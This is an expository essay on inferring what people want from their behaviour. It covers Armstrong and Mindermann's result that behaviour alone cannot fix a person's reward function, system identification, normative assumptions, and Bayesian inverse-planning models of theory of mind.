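# Inferring what people want from their behaviour and a theory of mind

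## Three kinds of access to an agent, and the kind people have to each other

People infer what others believe, want and feel by observing their behaviour and interpreting it with an intuitive psychology, a set of assumptions about how behaviour relates to mental states. Psychologists call this a theory of mind. They also use the term for the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to oneself.

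Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives the example of someone who steps onto a stage to speak in public and freezes. The audience sees the person standing still and concludes that they are afraid. Stillness alone would also fit a speaker who is pausing for effect or has lost their place in their notes. The audience infers fear because it believes that people who freeze in front of a crowd are probably frightened.

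Armstrong works on AI safety, and he became interested in the stage through the problem of value learning, which is how to have a machine learn what people want instead of writing down its objective in advance. Written objectives easily go wrong. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), illustrates this with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and gets exactly that, including his food, water and daughter. Since people seem to infer what others want without a written specification, an obvious proposal is to have the machine do the same by watching people. Whether this can work depends on what the audience in the hall has that a machine watching the same stage would lack.

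### Policy, reward function and planner

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning task of inferring what an agent wants from its observed behaviour. Three terms from this field make the question precise, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines them as follows.

A policy is the complete map from situations to an agent's actions. The speaker's policy would list what she does in every situation, on stage and off. A reward function formally represents the agent's preferences by scoring how much she wants each action or outcome. In the paper, it assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world. A planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it includes all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R)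 = π.

An observer sees only the policy, π. A decomposition of that policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it. An audience member who thinks "she wants to give this talk, but her nerves have got the better of her" has informally decomposed the speaker's policy into a reward function that scores giving the talk highly and a planner that fails in front of three hundred people.

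### A robot with its program hidden, open and labelled

Armstrong sorts the ways of knowing an agent into three levels, which are easiest to see with a robot. (A reader who commented on the post restated the levels in much this way.)

An investigator has black-box access to the robot if she can put it into a situation and record what it does, but can't see how its program produces that behaviour. If she can try every situation, her access is full, and in principle she can write down the robot's whole policy. Usually she can try only some, so her access is partial. Someone who has watched the robot clear tables in a café for a week also has partial black-box access, and may have no idea what it does when the fire alarm rings.

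Now suppose she can open the program and run it step by step, but random strings have replaced all the names in it. She can see that module qx7 sends a number to module b41 and that b41 drives the wheels. This is white-box access. Because she has the whole program, she can also work out the policy by running it, but she isn't told what qx7 is for. With partial white-box access, she also couldn't open some of the modules.

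In the last case, the program comes with labels showing which module holds the robot's beliefs, which holds its preferences, and which selects the action. Armstrong calls this structured white-box access, and it requires the labels to be correct. An investigator who has all the labels can look up what the robot wants. If she has labels for only part of the program, she has to guess at the rest.

As Armstrong observes, complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level, so the difficulties arise when access is partial or when someone tries to infer one level from another. Inferring mechanism from behaviour is hard in a different way from inferring labels from mechanism.

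### From behaviour to mechanism

Engineers have worked for decades on getting from the lowest level of access to the middle one, in a field called system identification. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes the field as part art and part science, in which an engineer records the inputs and outputs of a changing system and builds a mathematical model from them. Armstrong took his three levels from this field at Rebecca Gorman's suggestion, and warned that he was not an expert in it.

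The difficulty arises even in very simple machines. Imagine two machines that each hold a single internal quantity, starting at zero. At each step, the first machine halves its quantity, adds the input, and displays twice the result. The second halves its quantity, adds twice the input, and displays the result itself. If each receives a single pulse of size 1, both displays read 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. The displays will match for every other sequence of inputs too, although the machines differ inside.

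Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, treat the general case. Leaving noise aside, they study systems of the form

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t
y_t = C x_t + D u_t

where u is the input, y the output and x the hidden internal state. Any invertible matrix T yields another system, with TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹ and D in place of A, B, C and D, whose output for every input is the same. (In the two machines above, T is simply the number 2.) This holds even among models that use the smallest possible number of internal states, so stripping out superfluous parts does not help. If superfluous parts are allowed, the possibilities multiply further. Armstrong mentions useless epicycles, and angels who push particles about in just such a way as to mimic general relativity. He also mentions a respectable case from physics, the matrix and wave formulations of quantum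 mechanics, which look very different and proved to be equivalent.

Engineers can nevertheless choose a model because they bring something else to the data, often the model's purpose. Armstrong sums up this attitude as going with what works. A linear regression is good enough for many rough jobs but would be a foolish way to calibrate a sensitive particle detector. Ljung gives a statistical reason for this attitude. A model's expected squared error consists of bias and variance. Making the set of candidate models more flexible reduces bias but increases variance, because a flexible model also fits the noise. The best compromise usually keeps some bias even where an unbiased model exists, so Ljung writes that engineers should "not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations".

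They can also restrict the candidates before looking at the data, using what they already know about the system. A grey-box model combines such knowledge with measurements. Ljung's example is an immersion heater in a tank of water. A linear model from the voltage to the water temperature will not fit. An engineer who knows from school that heating depends on power, and hence on the square of the voltage, can square the input first and then has a good chance with a linear model. For harder systems, *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) lists other auxiliary information, such as steady-state measurements, possible symmetries and the presence of hysteresis. Bryutkin and colleagues restrict the candidates more formally, by fixing in advance a canonical form, a standard way of writing the system down that leaves exactly one set of parameters for each input-output behaviour.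 This removes the ambiguity and makes the statistics much better behaved. But the canonical form is a convention, so an engineer cannot use it to find out which of the two halving machines is on the bench.

Simplicity is the remaining aid. Ljung says the engineer has to approach the data with "a prejudice of some sort", typically that nature is simple. The engineer applies this prejudice by choosing the model that minimises the sum of its misfit to the data and a penalty for its complexity. Armstrong thinks simplicity is very effective for getting from black box to white box.

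Armstrong's white box differs in one way from the engineering concept he borrows. In Ljung's vocabulary, an engineer builds a white-box model from physical first principles, by writing down the known relations between the relevant variables. The engineer therefore knows from the start which variables are temperatures and which are voltages. Armstrong's white box contains only the agent's mechanism, without labels for the parts that represent preferences, and anyone who wants to know what the agent prefers needs those labels.

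### From mechanism to labels

Armstrong draws his agent as a diagram in which observations feed a module labelled "beliefs" and a module labelled "preferences", and both feed an action selector. Swapping the two labels changes neither the connections nor the agent's behaviour, but the module that was described as the agent's preferences is now described as its beliefs, and vice versa. The labels play no part in the mechanism, which Armstrong illustrates by labelling one of the modules "Tuna".

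Armstrong accepts that people do not assign words like "belief" at random, but replies that the problem is finding a good reason for a label. Suppose the investigator requires a diagram of the right shape, in which two modules take in observations and pass something on to a third. This excludes "Tuna" but still allows the swap. The investigator can also meet the requirement in a worse way. Since nothing has yet fixed the size of the modules, the investigator can shrink "beliefs" and "preferences" to wires that only relay the observations, and move the rest of the agent into the "action selector".

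Armstrong argues that the shrunken version takes fewer words to describe than the sensible one, because the description doesn't have to specify the boundaries between the modules. A preference for simple descriptions will therefore tend to pick the shrunken version, so it becomes a hindrance here rather than a help. Armstrong and Mindermann had already argued this formally for planners and reward functions.

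One commenter on the post was not convinced, and argued that boundaries between modules add very little to a program's length and that programmers divide code into reusable parts because doing so makes programs shorter. In the commenter's example, hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period, and anyone who has described the players' aims separately from their skills needs to change only the aims. Armstrong replied that the division which makes a program shortest will probably not be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that a division which comes easily to people, who have a theory of mind, may not come easily to an agent without one. He conceded that it might, and that somebody should find out by experiment. The hockey example seems to show that some separation of aims from abilities makes a description shorter, but not that the shortest description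 of a human being would separate them where people do.

Researchers can have complete white-box access to an artificial neural network, and in one case they have counted the readings that remain possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three units each, to compute XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on its own, and looked for ways to read the units in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each. Choosing the sparsest part did not single out one explanation. They repeated this with many networks, and every network had more than one reading. Widening the inner layers from two units to five raised the median number of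 readings from 38 to about 910,000, while training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

These are toy networks, and a logic gate is much simpler than a belief. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large models, but add that someone would have to show why. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, an investigator who may use any mapping between a network's inner states and the steps of an algorithm can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. Even networks with random, untrained weights scored over 80 per cent on the usual measure of a match. Allowing only linear mappings prevents these trivial matches, but that restriction is the investigator's own assumption.

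So something other than the mechanism has to justify the labels. Armstrong proposes adding explicit assumptions about how beliefs and preferences behave, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Another commenter raised the possibility that no module corresponds to "preferences" and that the word is only part of an observer's description of the agent.

### What people have of each other

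Armstrong writes that people "seem to have a mixture" of two kinds of access to each other, black-box and structured white-box. They can observe each other's behaviour, and they have an internal theory of mind that supplies information such as the link between freezing on a stage and fear. This is an informal observation, made in passing in one sentence of the post, and he reports no experiment and cites no psychology to support it.

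It is hard to dispute that people have black-box access to each other, though that access is partial. The audience may never have seen this speaker before, and even a husband or sister has seen her in only a small fraction of the situations that her policy covers.

The audience's white-box access to the speaker consists of a model of people in general, not a view into her head. The model's parts are already labelled, such as fear, which crowds often cause and which can stop a person from moving. The audience applies this model to the woman on the stage because it assumes she is built like everyone else. If she is built differently, or is an actress playing a frightened speaker, the model still gives the same answer, but the answer is wrong. An investigator with real structured white-box access to the speaker could not make that mistake.

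In engineering terms, the audience is closer to having a grey-box model. Before the speaker appears, it already has a restricted set of candidates, and it uses her behaviour to choose among them. Engineers check a model against data they didn't use to build it, and the audience can do something similar by predicting that, if the speaker is afraid, her voice will probably shake when she starts. But this kind of check only tests predictions, and swapping "beliefs" and "preferences" left every prediction unchanged. A theory of mind could therefore predict behaviour very well and still have its labels in the wrong places.

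People do tend to agree on where the labels go. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge each other to be irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Their theorem implies that behaviour alone could not produce this agreement, so they conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about an agent's preferences or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. Three hundred people who share an assumption will agree about the speaker even if it is false of her. This leaves open where people get the labels and whether the labels are right.

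## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

The audience in the hall saw a few seconds of one speaker's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy and how the world responds to each of her actions. This observer predicts her perfectly, so watching her longer would add nothing. Even so, the observer cannot tell what she wants without assuming something about how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove part of this claim. Another part holds only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define. They argue for the last part but call it a conjecture.

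### Four accounts of one person's eating

Suppose a woman eats fruit every morning and cake every night. Suppose also that morning and night are the only situations, and fruit and cake the only choices. These two habits are then her whole policy, and at least four combinations of what she wants and how she acts on it would produce them.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | Best food for her at night |
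|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent taste | Morning: fruit +1, cake −1. Night: cake +1, fruit −1 | Picks the food with the higher score | Cake |
| Perverse anti-optimiser | Morning: cake +1, fruit −1. Night: fruit +1, cake −1 | Picks the food with the lower score | Fruit |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Takes fruit in the morning and cake at night, whatever the scores | Either |
| Weak will | Fruit +1, cake −1, morning and night | Picks the higher score in the morning, takes cake at night whatever the scores | Fruit |

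Most people would immediately dismiss the anti-optimiser and the woman without preferences. They might hesitate between consistent taste and weak will, because they know people of both kinds.

Suppose a helper decides what food to put on her table at night. If the helper believes her tastes are consistent, it serves cake. If she is in fact weak-willed, the cake scores −1 where fruit would have scored +1, so she ends up 2 points worse off. Scores run from −1 to 1, so this is the largest possible loss on a single choice, even though the helper predicted her behaviour perfectly.

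### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's general setting, the world has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for what follows each action in each state. The observed policy π specifies one action for each state, and a planner p and reward function R are compatible with it if p(R) = π.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Observing π therefore places no restriction on R and only a weak one on p. Even if someone chose the scores for fruit and cake at random, some planner would produce the observed behaviour from them.

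Asking the woman what she wants does not solve this problem, because what she says is also part of her policy. A weak-willed woman might say "I wish I ate less cake", but so might one who loves cake and likes to sound virtuous. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if the listener makes assumptions about her honesty and self-knowledge.

The gap also appears in the probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer has to average over the possible planners:

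P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

This expression cannot be calculated until someone specifies P(p), a view of which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be never follows from what is without an extra assumption. In this case, the person's behaviour corresponds to what is, and her reward function to what ought to be.

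How much could ignorance of R cost? The regret of a policy, for a given reward function and starting state s, is the best long-run return anyone could obtain minus the return which that policy obtains. Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017, for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, that every policy π satisfies

max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

Whatever the helper does, then, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's return under −R is the negative of its return under R, so its regrets under the two functions add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R. At least one of those regrets must therefore be half the gap or more. For the woman's supper, the gap is 2. A helper that always serves cake loses 2 if she wants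 fruit. One that tosses a coin every night loses 1 on average whether she wants fruit or cake, and no other policy has a better worst case.

Armstrong and Mindermann adapted this bound by treating the planner as the source of the corruption. A reviewer of their conference submission thought this added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and advised them to emphasise simplicity. This was good advice, because a worst-case bound covers every reward function, however far-fetched, and an observer would normally want to discount the far-fetched ones.

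### Older ambiguities, and why they are milder

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known since the field's first papers that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between representational and experimental ambiguity.

Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. This ambiguity is harmless, since scoring the preferred food 1 and the other 0 describes the same preference as scoring them +1 and −1.

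Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too few situations. Someone who has only watched the woman choose between fruit and cake doesn't know where she ranks cheese. If she chooses optimally, the observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching her in more environments.

Much of the recent mathematics concerns a subtler case called potential shaping, which adds Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)] to the reward for each action. Here Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, s is the current state, s′ is the state that follows, and β is the discount on future rewards. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from the Φ of the starting state, which no action can change, so the agent behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in a fixed environment, an expert's behaviour therefore identifies her rewards only up to additions of this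 form, however rich the data. This holds even when the observer knows exactly how her choices depend on her rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar limit where several agents interact. Its learner changes the environment that the other agent faces and pursues a weaker goal than recovering the reward exactly.

In all these cases the observer knows the planner, so new environments help by showing what that planner chooses in them. When the planner is unknown, a new environment only makes the policy longer, and some planner still returns that longer policy regardless of the reward. If somebody offers the woman cheese, we can extend each of the four accounts to fit whatever she does with it.

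### What a preference for simplicity can rule out

The usual way to escape a result like Theorem 1 is to prefer simple hypotheses. No Free Lunch theorems establish that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems, but that average gives full weight to patternless problems that nobody cares about. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), under a prior that favours simple problems, some methods do better than others on average, though the advantage may be small. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether favouring simplicity also works for inferring preferences.

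They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Three "degenerate" decompositions are very simple by this measure, although they are useless as accounts of what anyone wants.

- The indifferent planner p_π returns the policy π whatever the reward, and its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate score. Its partner is the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to everything else.
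- The anti-greedy planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest score, and its partner is −R_π.

All three pairs of planner and reward produce the policy π. The indifferent planner returns π by definition. Only the action that the policy takes scores 1 under R_π, so the greedy planner picks that action. For any planner p, the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

All three pairs appear in the table of the woman's eating. She has no preferences in the first pair and is the perverse anti-optimiser in the last. The account in which her taste is consistent is the greedy pair with its scores rescaled. A sensible account and a degenerate one can coincide in a world with two meals, but they differ in a larger world, where R_π implies that she wanted every slip of the tongue and every missed train.

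The degenerate pairs are nearly as short as a compatible pair can be. Running p on R produces the policy for every compatible pair, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a brief wrapper to the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this".

The length of the wrapper depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if it takes at most c extra bits to turn a compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or to negate both its members. In such a language, the shortest compatible pair can also be converted this way, so each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest.

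The same argument applies to the pair (−p, −R). It produces the same policy as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel, and its length differs from that of (p, R) by at most c bits. The description of a woman who wants to be healthy and has the usual human failings is therefore about as complex as the description of one who wants to be ill and has those failings in reverse.

The proof of this depends heavily on c being small. Armstrong and Mindermann support this condition by pointing out that the wrappers need very little code in standard languages. The greedy planner, for example, requires a loop over the actions, a comparison and a stored value. But they rely on intuition for how small c has to be. A reviewer of the version they submitted had complained that the corresponding constant might be large, and asked for upper bounds.

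The size of c matters because a simplicity prior roughly halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit. A difference of 3 bits gives odds of 8 to 1, while a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Since the competing pairs predict the same behaviour, no later observation will change these odds. If negating both members of a pair takes only a few bits, an observer who relies on simplicity will never be sure whether the woman wants something or its opposite.

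Other measures of complexity do not obviously help. Running time may not rule out the greedy pair. Its planner would ordinarily have to run the whole policy once for each available action to find the one that scores 1, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner able to read its reward function's program could recognise the wrapper, run the policy once, and return the result. The indifferent pair already runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial member. Requiring the two members to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest. In the example of the eater, a planner that is greedy in the morning and indifferent at night is the weak-willed woman's planner.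 We cannot tell from her policy whether the reward function's scores at night are +1 and −1 or zero.

In his introduction to a republished post where Armstrong gave the argument informally, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to regularisation, the many techniques machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models. Shah still took the proof as suggesting that those techniques would fail too.

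### Is the sensible account more complex?

On the argument so far, the degenerate accounts are about as simple as the best. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe (their Conjecture 9) that the accounts people would endorse are considerably more complex, so choosing the simplest account would rule them out. They cannot formalise this conjecture, because formally defining a reasonable account would more or less solve the original problem.

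Their main argument is that a reasonable account of human error has to be detailed. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reasonable planner has to specify how strong this effect is, why it appears stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects the particular person.

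They add that much of this detail does not come from the person's behaviour. People in different cultures explain the same conduct differently. Within one culture, people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can alter what people report about their own values. A decomposition therefore carries information about whoever made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. The most explicit attempt, the economists' notion of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, but someone who misses a goal she could have achieved did not necessarily want to miss it.

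These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A reasonable account of an enormously complex policy may itself be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate that policy. Human behaviour comes from brains, so if brains contain something like goals and an imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them too. The degenerate pairs would then be a few bits longer than the sensible one. The failure of past searches is compatible with this possibility, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the failure is not proof.

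Armstrong and Mindermann have a better answer, based on the detail about errors. From any decomposition, we can compute how far the person falls short of her own reward in each state. The shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and constant for the anti-greedy pair. For a reasonable pair, it varies from state to state in a complicated way. If no short program can extract that pattern from the policy, the reasonable pair has to store it and must be longer. The conjecture therefore depends on whether a short program could do this, which nobody has settled. The reviewer who called this an unjustified assumption in their submission found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, but the explanation is not a proof.

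### Physics, hockey and computer files

Rival theories in physics can also agree in every prediction, yet simplicity works there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses the example of angels that mimic general relativity. No experiment will ever favour Einstein over the angels, but a physicist can use either theory to predict an orbit, so the choice makes no practical difference. The choice does matter for preferences, because a helper takes the reward function out of the pair and tries to maximise it. A commenter on the post described someone who drinks coffee every day. A machine might infer that she would rather not, and drinks it only because she cannot wake up without it. By the same kind of reasoning, and just as consistently with what people do, it might infer that people want heroin and are making a mistake in not trying it, since they would act as if they wanted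 it once they had.

The objection that modular programs are shorter, which the hockey teams illustrated, challenges Conjecture 9. Armstrong left the matter to experiment, so the objection remains a good reason to doubt the conjecture. It does not affect the proofs, because a degenerate pair can use the modular program to compute the policy and add a wrapper. It also does not determine the sign, because a program with one module for aims and another for skills is just as modular with a minus sign in front of each. Describing a thousand people with a single shared skills module would not change this, since the sign could be reversed for all of them at once.

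A commenter on *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong's response to people who found his result hard to believe, compared a person's values to the names of files on a hard disk. A physicist who simulated every particle in a computer could predict what it does without mentioning files, but files are very useful for making a rough prediction. The commenter argued that the supposed proof that people have no values would also prove that computers have no files if a few words were changed. A loose definition is enough in practice. Files are roughly what appears in the file viewer, and values are roughly what a person's actions promote better than most alternative actions would.

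The comparison is right that talk of values need not be empty just because physics does not single out an agent's values. But the commenter's loose definition of values is itself an assumption about rationality, which is exactly what Armstrong considers necessary. In the same post, Armstrong describes disputes like this one, in which he says that B does not follow without A and his critic replies that A is obviously true. Since he intends to assume A anyway, they have little left to disagree about. The choice of interpretation also matters less for files than for values. Someone could store every bit on a disk inverted and use a viewer that inverts them back, and the user would not notice or care, but a helper that inverted someone's values would do her great harm.

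Another commenter, Veedrac, granted that simplicity cannot distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), but thought Armstrong had applied it to the wrong thing. Simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome with perfectly inverted competence. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation an observer adopts for some purpose, "not a fact about the world". He borrowed the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how people treat an object as a rational agent to predict it. Armstrong's purpose is to find out what the agent wants so that someone can provide it, and an interpretation that predicts behaviour well may be poorly suited to that purpose.

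Armstrong imagined an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider throws a switch, then press another button until the outsider throws the switch again, and so on. The agent may like the first button, in which case the switch acts on it like coercive brain surgery. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or it may like whichever button it is pressing, and the switch changes its tastes. The program contains nothing that would show which interpretation is right.

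Veedrac has a point if the two persons work differently inside, because simplicity may well favour one mechanism over the other, as it often does when engineers infer a mechanism from behaviour. If there is one mechanism under two descriptions, Armstrong is right that simplicity gives almost no basis for choosing between the descriptions. His further claim, that there is no fact about what an agent prefers, goes beyond the theorem. Even if behaviour and simplicity don't determine what an agent prefers, something else could.

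### The assumptions that close the gap

Many readers accept the result but think it is easily repaired. One commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. That seems enough to discard the theories that he pursues the opposite of what he wants or that he wants nothing. Armstrong agreed that any particular account is easy to exclude. Stating that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational takes very little information, and it rules out the degenerate pairs. But many other accounts remain, and he expected many of them to be simpler than the right one. He argued that anyone who gave enough examples to eliminate them all would have specified the right reward function by hand. The commenter still thought that a few simple constraints might be enough. Armstrong strongly disagreed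 and asked to see them formulated. The commenter then proposed a scoring rule that rewards a pair for predicting both what people do and what they avoid doing, and penalises complexity. They disagree about how many assumptions are needed, which the theorem does not specify.

Both men relied on normative assumptions, which can enter a system without anyone noticing. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong describes programmers building a clickbait detector. They gather examples and adjust the program until its classifications look right. At both steps they use their own judgement that people click on these articles without really wanting to read them, and no record of clicks contains that judgement.

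Formal work since then has tried to state the assumptions and keep them weak. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores whether a machine can learn both a person's biases and her rewards from data. The results suggest that this may be possible if the learned planner has to stay close to optimal. The method also assumes that the person has the same bias across many tasks, which the paper describes as a very strong assumption. Keeping the planner close to optimal rules out the perverse anti-optimiser, but does not by itself rule out the account on which she is perfectly rational and wants everything she does.

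*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) seeks every reward function consistent with the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators, given a declared bound on how far each falls short of the best behaviour. This avoids committing to a single model of how people err. In the fruit and cake example, suppose someone declares that the woman never loses more than half a point on a meal. The bound excludes the anti-optimiser, who loses 2 at every meal, and the weak-willed woman, who loses 2 every night. The remaining explanations are that she has consistent taste or that she has no preferences. If she is weak-willed, the declaration is false, but her meals will never reveal this. Such assumptions can do serious damage when they are wrong, but they are at least explicit enough to dispute.

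Ordinary people make no such declarations, and yet they infer one another's wants all day. Armstrong puts the case against his own result in these terms. He can tell what another person wants by watching her, she often confirms it, and his guess helps him to predict what she does next. He suggests that people have similar faculties for making these judgements. If E_H(h_K) is what person H concludes about K from K's observed history, and J is a second onlooker, then

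E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

where ȟ_K is K's history as K knows it from the inside. Given the shared faculty, one can go from behaviour to preferences, as his critics insist. Without it one cannot, as the theorem requires.

The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from people's agreement about each other that they share assumptions. They add that these assumptions must go beyond simplicity, and that people did not learn them from observation. The conclusion holds without Conjecture 9, provided that a person's wants and their exact opposites are about equally simple. If the two differed in complexity by three bits, an audience that judged only by simplicity would give odds of at most 8 to 1 that the frozen speaker would rather not be humiliated, and seeing more of her would never improve those odds. Real audiences are far more certain. The theorem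 rules out learning the assumptions from behaviour alone, when nothing yet fixes what the behaviour means, but it leaves open whether people are born with them or acquire them from others who already have them.

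## How people infer beliefs and desires from actions

People's agreement about one another implies that they share assumptions, which cognitive scientists have tried to identify. Their best-developed answer is that people expect each other to act more or less rationally. An observer can then ask which beliefs and desires would make a roughly rational person do what she has just done, and conclude that she probably has them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this method to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, and the visual system works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, a planner computes actions from beliefs and desires, and an observer works back from the actions to the beliefs and desires.

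Armstrong and Mindermann's formula did not specify which planners are likely. If the inverse planning account is right, people assign nearly all the probability to planners that usually pick the best available action.

### The formula and what it assumes

In its simplest form, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

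The left side is the probability the observer should assign to a combination of belief and desire after seeing the action. To find it, she calculates the right side for every combination she is considering and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the observer found each combination before the person acted. It also determines which combinations she considers at all. A motive that never occurred to her has a prior of zero, so no behaviour can lead her to infer it.

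The middle term is the planner. Most models use noisy rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value(a))

The value of an action is what the person expects to gain from it minus what she gives up to do it. This value depends on her beliefs, which may differ from the observer's. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best option when β is large. Each extra point of value multiplies the odds that she chooses one action over another by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1.

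This view of human error implies that people often make mistakes when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. It also treats each mistake as independent of the last, so it doesn't allow for habitual mistakes.

### A walk past a café

Suppose a woman walks past a nearby café and goes into one further away. The extra walk takes 1 off the value of going there, and β = 1. An observer considers three explanations. She may prefer the far café, which is worth 3 to her while the near one is worth 1. She may prefer the near café, which is worth 3 to her while the far one is worth 1. Or she may prefer the near café but think it is closed, so that she expects stopping there to be worth 0.

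| Explanation | Prior | Value of walking on | Value of stopping | Probability that she walks on | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café | 0.4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Prefers the near café | 0.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prefers the near café, thinks it closed | 0.2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the probability that she walks on is e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. Multiplying this by the prior of 0.4 gives 0.29. The other two rows give 0.02 and 0.10, so the total is 0.41. The posterior probability of the first row is therefore 0.29 divided by 0.41, or 0.71.

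Now suppose the observer realises that the woman saw an "open" sign in the near café's window. This rules out the third explanation and raises the probability that she prefers the far café to 0.94. The observer has revised a conclusion about her desires after learning about her beliefs, without seeing her do anything new.

The result also depends on β. At β = 0, the woman has a 50% chance of walking on under all three explanations, so the observer learns nothing from seeing her do it. At β = 5, she would almost never walk past if she preferred the near café and knew it was open, so the probability of that explanation falls to nearly zero. The explanation that she thinks it is closed still has a probability of 0.20, because both options are then worth 0 to her and a higher β does not make her more likely to choose either one.

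If β is −1, the woman tends to choose whatever is worse for her. If the observer considers only the first two explanations and gives them equal priors, the same walk now makes it 0.78 probable that she prefers the near café. This reverses the earlier conclusion, although only the observer's assumption about how she plans has changed.

β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the value, so reversing the sign of β and of every value, including costs, leaves every probability unchanged, just as with (p, R) and (−p, −R). An observer who uses a positive β is making the normative assumption that people tend to pursue what they want.

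### Circles in a maze

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed them animations of a circle moving through a maze. They told participants that each circle was a member of an intelligent alien species heading for a goal. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the middle that sometimes had a gap. The model penalised each step by its length, 1 along the grid and √2 diagonally, so a rational alien would take the shortest route. The animation stopped before the circle arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Sixteen people from MIT's subject pool judged 99 animations.

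An alien going around a solid wall could be heading for A or B, since both routes went that way. When the wall had a gap, an alien heading for B would have gone through it, so participants rated B much lower, even though the alien's movements up to that point were the same. They took account of a route the alien had not used, much as the observer of the café takes account of the option the woman passed up.

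In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

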